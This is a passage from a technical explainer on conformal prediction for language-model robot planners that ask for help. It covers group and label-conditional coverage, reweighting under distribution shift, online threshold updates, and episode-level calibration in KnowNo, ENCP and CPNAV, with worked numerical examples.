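The makers must also choose the groups before they look at the calibration scores. Suppose they notice from the scores that the planner did badly on a few foil tasks, and create a foil group for that reason. They chose those tasks because their scores were high, so a new foil task's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require groups that are fixed independently of the calibration data, though the makers may use other data, such as the planner's training examples, to find them.

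The robot also has to recognise that a task is hazardous before it can use the threshold for hazardous tasks, and a detector that reports "bowl" without "metal" may leave out the fact that makes the task hazardous. If a classifier assigns the groups, the guarantee for hazardous tasks applies to the tasks it flags, which may differ from the tasks that are hazardous.

Suppose the classifier flags 100 of the 1,000 tasks, including 40 of the 50 hazardous ones. Coverage of 90 percent among the flagged tasks permits ten misses, and all ten could be hazardous. Among the 900 unflagged tasks, it permits 90 misses, which could include the ten hazardous tasks that the classifier overlooked. Both groups would then meet their target, but the robot would cover only 30 of the 50 hazardous tasks.

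The makers may be able to identify hazardous tasks in the calibration data even if the robot can't identify them later. In that case, they can compute separate thresholds for hazardous and ordinary tasks and have the robot use the more inclusive one on every task. Coverage then holds in both groups, because the larger set contains everything the smaller one would have, but the robot asks more questions about ordinary tasks.

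### Calibrating on harmful cases alone

Tasks can also be grouped by their correct answer, which nobody knows when the robot acts. The usual version, label-conditional coverage, requires 1 − ε coverage for each label among the tasks where that label is correct. It suits problems whose labels have fixed meanings, such as "spam" and "email". In a multiple-choice planner, "B" stands for a different action each time, so coverage for the letter B would mean little. The exception is "an option not listed here", whose meaning never changes. Developers who worry that the robot will overlook unlisted actions could calibrate a separate threshold for that option, using the tasks where it was correct.

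Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, use this idea to decide when to reword a robot's instruction. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Rewording the instruction can help it a great deal or make it fail. The researchers trained a language model to reword the instruction while the robot works, which they call steering. They also trained a predictor that estimates from the first image and the instruction how much steering will raise the success rate. The robot uses steering if the estimate passes a threshold and otherwise keeps the original instruction.

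To set the threshold, they ran the robot with and without steering on altered scenes and reworded instructions that they had kept out of training. They kept only the cases in which steering lowered the measured success rate. They then applied the usual rank formula to the predictor's estimates in those cases, with α as the error level, which gives

P(robot uses steering | steering would be harmful) ≤ α.

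"Harmful" here means a lower chance of completing the task, which need not involve injury or damage. The robot applies one threshold to all cases, so only its makers need to know which ones are harmful. They can find out by running the robot both ways.

At α = 0.10 the threshold worked as intended:

| Setting | Threshold | Steering used when harmful | Steering used when helpful | Steering refused overall |
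|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | zero | 38.9% | 70.2% | 43.4% |
| Simulation | calibrated | 9.3% | 67.8% | 57.7% |
| Real robot arm | zero | 61.1% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Real robot arm | calibrated | 2.2% | 99.6% | 24.7% |

The uncalibrated rule steered whenever the predictor expected any improvement, so it steered in a large share of the cases where steering did harm. Calibration removed most of those errors and lost little useful steering. Overall success improved much less. In 10,000 simulated runs, the robot succeeded 70.9 percent of the time when it always used steering, 75.0 percent with the uncalibrated rule and 76.0 percent with the calibrated one. It would therefore be hard to tell from the overall success rate how often the robot used steering where it did harm. Jeong and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only while the alterations the robot meets follow the same distribution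 as those used for calibration.

### Overlapping groups and changing mixtures

Mondrian calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but the groups people care about often do. A single task can be hazardous, involve the microwave and contain a vague pronoun. Three such features produce eight combinations, and some may have hardly any calibration tasks.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, approach the problem through reweighting. Take the robot that covers no hazardous tasks and 94.7 percent of ordinary ones, and move it to a household where hazardous tasks are 20 percent of the work instead of 5. Its overall coverage drops from 90 to 76 percent. A robot with even coverage across the two groups would have kept its 90 percent under any mixture of them. Conditional coverage is therefore the same as coverage that survives a change in the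 mixture of situations. In symbols, coverage is exactly 1 − ε in every situation if and only if

E[ f(X) × (C − (1 − ε)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where X is the situation, f(X) is the weight given to it, and C is 1 if the set contains the correct label and 0 if it doesn't.

The impossibility result rules out requiring this for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues let the user choose a smaller family of weights. A family of only constant weights gives marginal coverage. Weights built from a list of groups, which may overlap, give coverage within each group. Smoother weights give coverage under gradual shifts towards some kinds of situation. The method computes a new threshold for each task instead of using one per group. It protects against changes in how often situations arise, if the chosen family includes those changes. It does not protect against changes in which action is correct in a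 given situation, which can also happen after a robot is calibrated.

For a list of groups, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage in each group is at least 1 − ε and at most

1 − ε + (number of groups) / ((N + 1) × the group's share of tasks).

The upper limit matters because coverage far above the target usually means large sets and many questions. With 400 calibration tasks, four groups and a hazardous group that makes up 5 percent of tasks, the added term is about 0.20, so at ε = 0.10 the limit exceeds 100 percent and has no effect. With 8,000 tasks the term falls to 0.01. A randomized version reaches exactly 1 − ε coverage in every group, but it adds no information about where a small group's threshold should be.

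*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes such reweighting as a partial way around the impossibility result. Users still have to decide in advance which groups or shifts matter, and only the average guarantee applies to a hazard they leave out. In tests reported in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the method of Gibbs and colleagues produced prediction sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because its guarantee is stronger.

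## When tasks or models change after calibration

Every guarantee so far assumes that the robot's new tasks come from the same source as its calibration tasks. If the tasks or the planner change, too many new scores may land above q, and coverage can drop to any level, even zero. Five kinds of change can cause this:

- The mix of situations changes. The robot gets more requests from the garage than before, but the right action in each situation stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
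- What counts as correct changes. The household moves its glasses to another cupboard, so the same instruction now calls for a different action.
- The makers replace or update the planner, which then scores the same tasks differently.
- Someone picks inputs that make the planner fail, for example by putting a misleading label on a bottle.
- The robot's own decisions alter the data. Pedestrians step aside because of the way it moves, or it learns the correct answer only on tasks where it asks.

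Replacing the planner is the easiest change to correct for, because the new model can be run on the stored calibration tasks to compute a new threshold. A person usually has to mark the correct options again, since the new planner writes its own. Keeping the old threshold is risky even if the new model is better. Suppose the old threshold is 0.18 and the new planner always gives its top option a probability of 0.99. Every prediction set then contains only that option, so the robot never asks for help and coverage equals the planner's accuracy. If the planner is right 80 percent of the time, coverage is 80 percent instead of the intended 90.

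### Reweighting for a new mix of tasks

When only the mix changes, the old calibration tasks are still informative but come in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions by giving each situation x a weight w(x), the probability of x in current use divided by its probability during calibration. This is the density ratio. Calibration task i then counts for a share

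p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_N) + w(X_new)).

The new task also has a share, with w(X_new) as the numerator, and the method treats the task's unknown score as infinite. The threshold q is the smallest score for which the shares of all scores no greater than q total at least 1 − ε. When all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose 20 of 400 calibration tasks were in the garage and ε is 0.10. The ordinary rule leaves 39 scores above q. Say 12 of them belong to garage tasks, because the planner is bad with tools. The household then starts renovating, and garage tasks rise from 5 to 30 percent of all tasks.

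| | Garage | Elsewhere | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration tasks | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Share of current use | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Weight per task | 6 | 0.74 | – |
| Total weight | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Coverage with the old threshold | 40% | 93% | 77% |
| Coverage after reweighting | 75% | 98% | 91% |

For a new garage task, the weights add up to 406, and at most a tenth of that, 40.6, may lie above q. The new task uses up 6, which leaves 34.6 for calibration tasks. If the 11 highest scores come from five garage tasks and six others, they weigh 34.4 together, so q becomes the 12th-highest score instead of the 40th-highest. (If the 12th-highest score also comes from the garage, q is the same for new tasks elsewhere.)

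Reweighting restores the average, but the robot still misses the correct option in a quarter of garage tasks. With a separate threshold for each room, the makers could aim for 90 percent coverage in both without knowing the new shares, but the garage threshold would be based on only 20 tasks. Reweighting also makes the threshold less stable, because a few tasks carry much of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw², the effective sample size falls from 400 to about 173.

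The method requires three conditions. The correct action in each situation must be the same as before. Calibration must have included every kind of situation that can now arise, because no weight can make up for a room the makers never sampled. The makers must also know the density ratio or estimate it accurately. They can estimate it from unlabelled tasks, and if the weights depend only on the room, they just need to count the tasks in each room. But these weights are right only if the mix of tasks within each room has stayed the same. If the renovation replaces "fetch the screwdriver" with "open the paint thinner", the weight of 6 goes to the wrong tasks. Weighting by the full text of instructions and scenes would avoid this, but that ratio is much harder to estimate. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler ratio of app frequencies in its gate for phone agents, and clips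 extreme ratios.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 percent of test cases without a shift and 82.2 percent after the researchers changed the mix of test cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8 percent, though coverage varied more from split to split. The researchers could use the true weights because they had created the shift themselves.

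### How much coverage a change can cost

Makers often don't know what has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the damage that holds for any kind of change:

coverage lost ≤ (w_1 d_1 + … + w_N d_N) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_N).

The weights here are numbers between 0 and 1 that the makers fix in advance, not density ratios. Each d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after calibration task i and the new task swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the tasks are independent, d_i is at most 2D_i − D_i², where D_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of task i and the new task.

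In the garage example, D is 0.25 because a quarter of all tasks have moved from one room type to another. With equal weights, the formula limits the loss of coverage to about 44 percentage points, while the actual loss was 13. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit here, because changing a quarter of the tasks can change coverage by at most 25 points. A robot that covered no garage tasks would lose about 24 points, close to that limit.

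The weights help when some of the calibration data are recent. Suppose the household started renovating before the last 100 of the 400 calibration tasks. With equal weights, the limit on the loss is 33 points. If each task instead weighs 3 percent less than the one after it, the limit falls to 2 points, but the threshold is then based on the equivalent of about 66 equally weighted tasks.

Unlike density ratios, fixed weights require no knowledge of what changed, and if nothing changed, coverage stays at 1 − ε. The limit also holds when what counts as correct changes. However, D is unknown in practice, so makers can use the formula to choose sensible weights but rarely to certify a level of coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that compares only the nonconformity scores, so new wallpaper doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage if it doesn't affect the planner's scores.

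### Updating the threshold during use

A robot that learns the correct answer after each task can adjust its threshold as it goes. One such method, quantile tracking, uses the rule

q_next = q + γ × (err − ε),

where err is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, each miss raises q by 0.045 and each covered task lowers it by 0.005, so nine covered tasks cancel one miss. Once q is high enough, the set includes every option and cannot miss. The share of misses therefore approaches ε in the long run, whatever the tasks are and however they change.

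The rule needs labels, and a robot that acts on a singleton may never learn whether it was right. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) handles missing labels by dividing each threshold update by the probability of seeing the label. A label the robot would see one time in five then counts five times as much. This works only if every task has some chance of getting a label. If the robot sees labels only when it asks, wrong singletons never move the threshold. In the experiments, a person also stepped in at random 20 percent of the time.

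Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had learned to carry a cup to one place. Partway through the trial, the expert began to want the cup somewhere else. The expert intervened about 60 percent of the time in that episode, up from about 20 percent before. The figure was about 30 percent for a method that asks for help when several copies of the robot's policy disagree. The robot's prediction intervals missed the expert's action up to 40 percent of the time just after the change, and about 20 percent of the time later. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally well.

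### Conformal Decision Theory and the early period

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea to decisions directly, without prediction sets. A number λ controls how boldly the robot acts. After each decision the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λ_next = λ + η × (ε − loss).

Here ε is the average loss the user accepts and η is the step size. A large loss makes the robot more cautious, and small losses slowly make it bolder. The guarantee requires a safe setting, λ_safe, such that if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The average loss after t steps is then at most

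ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The bound follows from summing the updates. The average loss equals ε plus (λ_1 − λ_next)/(ηt), so it can stay far above ε only if λ keeps falling. But λ cannot fall more than Kη below λ_safe, because the losses there are small enough that the updates raise it again. The proof assumes no probability distribution, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses every task.

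For a robot that asks for help, let it act when the planner's top confidence exceeds 1 − λ and otherwise ask. The loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0 the robot always asks, so λ_safe is 0 and K is 1, assuming the person answers correctly. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the bound allows the following numbers of wrong actions:

| Tasks so far | Starting at λ = 0.5 | Starting at λ = 0 |
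|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 16 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 51 |

A robot that starts with λ at 0.5 can get its first 11 tasks wrong before it always asks, because each error lowers λ by only 0.0475. Starting at 0 avoids this but makes the robot ask about everything at first. Errors can also cluster later. After 1,000 tasks without an error, λ rises from 0 to 2.5, and the robot could then make 53 wrong actions in a row while its average error rate stays within the bound. Capping λ at 1 would reduce that to 22 without weakening the bound. A 5 percent average over the year offers little protection if one of those actions could start a fire.

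The robot also needs feedback about its errors. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) explains that the theory assumes the agent observes the truth after some delay. If the person never reports a wrong action, the robot records a loss of 0 and acts less cautiously.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy plaza, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The update adjusted how strongly the planner avoided people, aiming to keep the robot at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. With a step size of 50, the robot met this target, averaging 3.3 metres, but still collided with someone. With step sizes of 100 to 1,000, it had no collisions and crossed in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that steered around calibrated prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every step size tried. These results all come from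 one scene.

### When an adversary or the robot changes the inputs

A guarantee that holds only on average over time is weak protection against someone who tries to make the planner fail on a particular task. Adversarially robust conformal prediction protects each task if the adversary's changes are limited. If no permitted change can raise a nonconformity score by more than M, the makers add M to q. With q = 0.82 and M = 0.10, the confidence threshold falls from 0.18 to 0.08. For a planner that reads text, though, a few added words might lower the correct option's confidence from 0.90 to 0.05. M would then be at least 0.85, so every option would pass and the robot would always ask for help.

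In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) apply this method to changes that the robot itself causes. In their simulation, a car plans a route that stays outside a safety radius around a pedestrian's predicted path. The pedestrian moves away from the car, so a new route changes the pedestrian's path and makes the old calibration data misleading. The radius was meant to contain the true path 90 percent of the time, but when it was calibrated only once, on a pedestrian who did not react, it almost never did. Recalibrating after each round of driving also failed in the early rounds, because each radius was based on the previous plan.

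Their repair adds a margin for the next change of plan:

new radius = q + β × (size of the change in the plan),

where β limits how far a given change in the car's controls can move the pedestrian. Coverage then stayed at the target, and the radius settled at 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the outdated calibration. The method needs a valid β and a first plan that is already safe. In a second simulation, with small drones that had learned to avoid one another, even the outdated radius led to no collisions, because the other drones barely changed their behaviour.

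Asking for help also changes the data. Feliren and colleagues, whose navigation method lost coverage of whole routes in unfamiliar buildings, point out that help alters what the robot sees next, so their guarantee does not extend to assisted runs. Recalibrating on the answers a robot collects when it asks for help leaves out the errors it made confidently, without asking. Developers can avoid this by labelling a random sample of all tasks, including those on which the robot acted alone.

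### Limiting a new policy by a safe one

Ordinary reweighting assumes that the new mix of tasks does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this with feedback covariate shift, where the new mix does depend on that data. This happens when developers use calibration data to decide how the robot should behave, because its behaviour then determines the data it encounters.

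Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn the problem around. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The makers know the probabilities under both the old and the new policy, so they know exactly how the choice of actions will shift. They start with a safe policy whose average loss is within the user's risk budget α, and limit how far a new policy may depart from it:

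limited policy(action) ∝ min(new policy(action), β × safe policy(action)).

Here β caps the ratio between the two policies and is unrelated to the pedestrian's β. Suppose the safe policy acts alone 20 percent of the time and asks for help 80 percent of the time, while the new policy does the reverse. Suppose also that 10 percent of unassisted actions are wrong, and that each wrong action has a loss of 1.

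| Cap β | Acts alone | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 4 (new policy) | 80% | 8.0% |

With a risk budget of 5 percent, the makers would choose β = 1, before correcting for limited data. In practice they don't know the 10 percent, so they estimate the loss at each cap from recorded decisions of the safe policy, weighting each decision by how much more or less likely the limited policy is to make it than the safe policy. They add a worst-case loss for the unseen next decision. They start at the safest cap and raise it until the estimate first exceeds α, then keep the last cap that passed. They stop at the first failure because the loss may not rise steadily with β, and a higher cap could pass by chance.

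Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration example were different. The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments approximate them. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable. Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee is marginal.

The safe policy must also have some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take. A robot that always asks for help is safe, but its data don't show what happens when it acts alone. In principle, developers could use the method when they replace a planner, with the old planner as the safe policy, if they can compute the probability that each planner assigns to the recorded actions.

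The published tests do not involve robot planners. In one, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of biomolecule design, where many sequences are invalid. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon invalid. The method kept that share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60 percent slightly improved the final designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A household robot would need a much lower limit, and with little calibration data the worst-case term alone could exceed it.

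## Guarantees over a whole sequence of steps

Most household jobs take several decisions. To heat a bowl of soup, a robot must open the microwave, put in the right bowl, close the door and press start. Under KnowNo's rules, the task fails if the correct option is missing from the prediction set at any of these steps, because the robot then does something wrong or the person stops it. The user therefore needs coverage of the whole episode (one complete attempt at a task), which is harder to achieve than coverage at each step.

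### From step coverage to episode coverage

If the sets contain the correct option at 95 percent of steps, and misses at different steps are independent, the chance that a ten-step episode has no miss is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

| Steps in the episode | Episodes with no miss at 95% step coverage | Step coverage needed for 95% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 98.3% |
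| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.8% |

Real steps are rarely independent. A planner that misunderstands the instruction may get every step wrong. With 95 percent coverage at each step, the share of ten-step episodes without a miss could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no episode has more than one miss, to 95 percent, if a miss at one step always means a miss at all ten. The user can't tell from step coverage alone where in that range the robot falls. A limit on harm per step has the same problem.

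A crude remedy is to divide the error level by the number of steps. With ten steps and a target of 95 percent, each step gets an error level of 0.5 percent, and the episode guarantee holds regardless of how misses at different steps are related. But this requires knowing the number of steps in advance and having at least 199 calibration examples for each one. Ren and colleagues also consider it too conservative, meaning that it produces larger sets than the target requires.

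### Why pooled steps are not exchangeable

The ranking argument doesn't apply to a calibration set that pools the scores from every step, such as 4,000 scores from 400 labelled episodes of ten steps each, even if the episodes themselves are exchangeable. Feliren and colleagues explain why in their paper on ENCP, a method for robots that follow directions through buildings. Steps in one episode share a history, so a confusing building can produce a run of high scores. Each action also changes what the robot sees next, which gives the steps a fixed order. And long episodes contribute more scores than short ones.

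Differences in episode length alone can cause many episodes to fail. Suppose 500 episodes have 18 easy steps each and another 500 have two hard steps each. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 steps are hard, so at ε = 0.10 a pooled threshold could miss all of them. Step coverage would be 90 percent, as requested, but half of the episodes would fail.

### Calibrating on the weakest step

KnowNo treats each episode as a single calibration example. Ren and colleagues take the planner's confidence in the correct option at each step and keep only the lowest. If the confidences in the microwave task are 0.96, 0.38, 0.91 and 0.94, the episode's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. They then sort the episode scores and take the k-th smallest as q, as they would for single decisions.

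Episodes drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, however closely their steps depend on one another. A new episode's score is therefore at most q with a probability of at least 1 − ε. By the definition of the score,

episode score ≤ q ⟺ lowest confidence in a correct option ≥ 1 − q ⟺ every correct option passes the threshold 1 − q.

If the robot applies the threshold 1 − q at every step, all of its sets contain the correct option in at least 1 − ε of episodes.

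This calibration defines a set of whole plans, those whose weakest step passes the threshold. The robot can't list that set at the start because it hasn't yet seen the later steps. But a plan's weakest step passes exactly when all its steps pass, so the robot can build the set as it goes by comparing the current options with the threshold. This wouldn't work if the episode's score were an average, because whether an option belonged in the set at the first step would depend on the planner's confidence at later steps.

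Guaranteeing coverage over a whole sequence requires a lower threshold. With ten independent steps, covering 90 percent of episodes means covering about 99 percent of steps, so the prediction sets must include even correct options that the planner rates very poorly, along with many wrong ones. One hard kind of step can also lower the threshold for all the easy ones. Wang and colleagues use the same worst-step score in CoFineLLM and try to recover some autonomy by training the model to produce smaller sets.

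Calibration also takes more work, because each episode counts as one example no matter how many steps someone has to label. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

The guarantee is still an average over short and long episodes, and long episodes have more steps at which a miss can occur. Suppose half the episodes have three steps and half have 30, and misses are independent and equally likely at every step. Overall coverage of 90 percent would then mean about 98 percent for the short episodes and 82 percent for the long ones. Separate thresholds for short and long episodes would equalize coverage, provided the designers can predict which tasks will be long.

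### Why calibration episodes follow correct actions

During calibration, the planner scores each step in a scene where all the earlier actions were correct. A robot that asks for help also takes only correct actions as long as its prediction sets include them, because it either carries out the only option in the set or gets the correct option from a person. Until the first time a set misses the correct action, the robot therefore sees the kind of scenes used in calibration, and after a miss the task has already failed. If the planner had acted alone during calibration, many of the scenes would have followed mistakes that the assisted robot doesn't make.

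The guarantee offers no protection after the first miss. A robot that has put the metal bowl in the microwave is in a situation unlike any in the calibration set. If its next prediction sets each contain only one action, it will close the door and press start without asking.

When a task can be done correctly in several ways, such as picking up three blocks in any order, the correct plans form a tree. Ren and colleagues calibrate along one branch of it, taking the acceptable option with the highest confidence at each step. When the robot later asks for help, the person must also choose the acceptable option that the planner ranks highest, even if they would prefer another, because the guarantee covers only that branch. To make this easier, the researchers show the options in order of confidence.

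### Sorting toy food

Ren and colleagues tested sequence-level calibration on a robot arm that sorted toy food. Each trial began with three of 28 possible items on a table. The robot had to put the ones a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the rest on a green one. The prompt gave only some of the person's preferences, such as liking corn and disliking pretzels, so the planner had to guess the others or ask.

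The target was 75 percent. The researchers again matched the planning success of KnowNo and Simple Set, the rule that adds up uncorrected scores, in simulation. They then ran 50 trials of each method.

| Measure | KnowNo | Simple Set | Robot that never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Trials completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps with help | 58% | 72% | none |
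| Trials with help | 92% | 100% | none |
| Average set size | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |

KnowNo's task success rate of 74 percent is close to the target, but with 50 trials chance alone typically moves the result by about six points. Help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot asked at least one question in 92 percent of trials. That is what one would expect from asking at 58 percent of steps. If each item takes one step and the questions are independent, the robot gets through all three items without asking in only 7 percent of trials. For someone who wants to leave the room while the robot works, the share of trials with a question matters more than the share of steps.

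### Breaking the mission into smaller jobs

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, also calibrate on the weakest step of a mission, but they give the language model shorter tasks. The user writes the mission in temporal logic, a formal language for expressing order and conditions, and describes each sub-task in ordinary language. For example, a mission might be to deliver a pen, but only after delivering either an apple or a drink. A conventional symbolic planner chooses the next sub-task, and the language model works out the actions. If the prediction set contains several actions, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the symbolic planner. It asks a person for help only if there is no alternative.

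At a target of 90 percent with Llama 2-13B, a small open-weight model, the help rate was 9 percent, compared with 81 percent for KnowNo when given the same missions in plain language. With Llama 3-8B, the rates were 20 and 67 percent. Smaller sub-tasks seem to account for much of the difference. When the researchers wrote a mission of four deliveries as four sub-tasks, the help rate was 10 percent. It rose to 35, 50 and 85 percent as they merged the deliveries into three sub-tasks, then two, then one.

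In exchange, the user has to write a formula. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that each mission has one correct plan, so it doesn't account for changes of sub-task that put the robot on a different plan. Such changes steer the robot towards sub-tasks on which the model is confident, but the model may be wrong about them.

The same research group has applied the idea to robot teams. Three robots with 17 possible actions each have 4,913 joint actions, too many for a language model to score at every step. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn, each taking account of the choices before it. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot needs help. The guarantee applies to the team's whole mission.

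Translating an instruction into a temporal logic formula can itself be a sequence of uncertain steps. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the formula one piece at a time. If its prediction set for a piece has several members, a second model produces its own set, and only the members in both sets are kept. If more than one is left, a person chooses between them. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 36.5 to 4 percent.

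### ENCP and routes of different lengths

Feliren and colleagues published Episode-Normalized Conformal Prediction (ENCP) in September 2026. Their agents follow written directions through scanned buildings. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, so both the length of the route and the number of available actions vary.

ENCP adjusts the nonconformity score to the agent's overall confidence at each step. Let p be the probability that the navigation policy gives to an action, and p_max the probability of its top action. The normalised score is

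(1 − p) / (2 − p_max).

An action enters the prediction set if its score is at most q, which means p ≥ 1 − q × (2 − p_max). The required probability is therefore lower at steps where p_max, the probability of the top action, is lower. With q = 0.6, an action needs a probability of at least 0.37 if the top action has 0.95, but only 0.04 if the top action has 0.40.

For each calibration route, Feliren and colleagues keep the highest normalised score that any correct action received, and they compute q from these scores. A new route's score is at most q exactly when every correct action on it is in its set, so the proof is the same as KnowNo's and works for routes of different lengths. The proof doesn't need the normalisation, which they added to help thresholds carry over between policies. They also tried learning the adjustment from data, but this made the sets larger without consistently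 improving coverage.

The experiments compared ENCP with pooled calibration on four navigation policies: DUET, HAMT and two versions of Recurrent VLN-BERT. Calibration used buildings from the policies' training data, and testing used new ones. The table gives the results at ε = 0.10 on R2R, a standard set of routes and directions.

| Policy | Pooled: step coverage | Pooled: average set size | ENCP: step coverage | ENCP: average set size |
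|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| VLN-BERT (PREVALENT) | 87.3% | 2.7 | 97.2% | 4.5 |
| VLN-BERT (OSCAR) | 88.6% | 3.1 | 97.1% | 4.5 |

Pooled calibration missed its target for all four policies, and did worse at looser error levels. At ε = 0.30, its sets for DUET and HAMT contained little more than the top action and covered about 61 percent of steps. These policies give the correct action almost all the probability at most steps, so most pooled scores are close to zero, and so is q. In Feliren and colleagues' results, pooled calibration met all three targets for HAMT on a second dataset, REVERIE, although they write that it fell short in every test.

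The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The new buildings probably lowered coverage too. ENCP aims to cover whole routes, so its step coverage should exceed 90 percent, and its sets are larger as a result. A stricter error level would also have raised the step coverage of pooled calibration, but without guaranteeing coverage of whole routes.

The theorem guarantees coverage over a whole route only if the calibration and test routes are exchangeable. When both came from the same pool, average coverage over 300 random splits was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, coverage fell below the target in five of the six combinations of policy and dataset. The theorem does not guarantee coverage for the sixth, HAMT on REVERIE, either, because the old and new buildings are not exchangeable.

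### Help along the route

Feliren and colleagues then simulated an agent that asks for help whenever its set exceeds a chosen size. The simulator answers with the correct action, which it knows from the goal and a complete map. These are the results for DUET on R2R:

| Agent asks when the set has | Success | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| never | 71.2% | 0% |
| more than 15 actions | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| more than 8 actions | 91.1% | 32.3% |
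| more than 1 action | 98.8% | 68.7% |

The paper doesn't define the ask rate, but the agent applies the rule at every step, so it is presumably the share of steps at which the agent asks for help. Only the last row follows KnowNo's rule. With a limit of eight actions, the agent takes the policy's top choice when it doesn't ask, and the correct action may be one of the other seven. The researchers also tried the different size limits on the test routes themselves, so the table doesn't show how well a limit chosen in advance would work. No human helpers took part.

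ENCP's guarantee doesn't extend to these assisted runs, because help changes what the agent sees later. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on sequences of correct actions.

### Backtracking instead of asking

In *CPNAV*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a prediction set to guide a robot's search for an object, such as a chair, in a home the robot has never seen. A vision-language model scores the possible movements, and the robot discards those below the calibrated threshold. It tries the best remaining movement and backtracks if none is left, without ever asking a person for help.

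Many routes can lead to the chair, so there is no single correct action at each step. For each of 500 simulated calibration episodes, the researchers search for the route to the goal whose lowest-scoring movement scores highest. The episode's nonconformity score is one minus that movement's score. With a target of 1 − ε, the robot then keeps every movement on such a route in at least 1 − ε of new episodes. The robot can reach the goal only if a route exists among its possible movements, it moves reliably, it backtracks through everything it has kept, and it has enough steps to do so.

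In simulation, Chen and colleagues set the error level at 0.30, which gave a threshold of 0.06. The robot therefore discarded only movements the model rated very poorly. It found the object in 86.0 percent of 200 episodes on HM3D, a collection of scanned homes, compared with 81.0 percent for an uncalibrated version. Both figures exceed the guaranteed 70 percent, so they are a weak test of the guarantee. A direct test would count how often the robot discarded part of the best route.

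Pruning seems to help mainly by saving steps. When the limit was 50 steps instead of 200, the success rate was 73.0 percent with calibration and 60.3 percent without it. But a tight limit may stop the robot before it has finished backtracking, and then the guarantee of reaching the goal no longer applies.

In 24 trials on a real robot in two apartments, calibration raised the number of successes from 16 to 20. The error level there was 0.45, and the calibration episodes again came from simulation. The guarantee therefore requires real apartments to be exchangeable with simulated ones, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

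## Who writes the options and what counts as correct

Coverage, whether for one step or a whole episode, concerns the labels of options that the planner itself produced. The value of a 90 percent guarantee therefore depends on which actions the planner lists and which of them its makers mark as correct.

### When the right action is not on the list

An example from Ren and colleagues shows how KnowNo's list of options can omit the action the person wanted. The planner is told that the kitchen has a top and a middle drawer, and is asked to put the Coke in the drawer. Its four options are to pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. If the person meant the middle drawer, a labeller has to decide whether "bottom drawer" is close enough or the correct label is "an option not listed here".

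A prediction set that contains "an option not listed here" covers every task in which the right action is missing from the robot's list. That option indicates only that the list may be incomplete and doesn't identify the right action. The task can still succeed under KnowNo's rules because the person then names the missing action.

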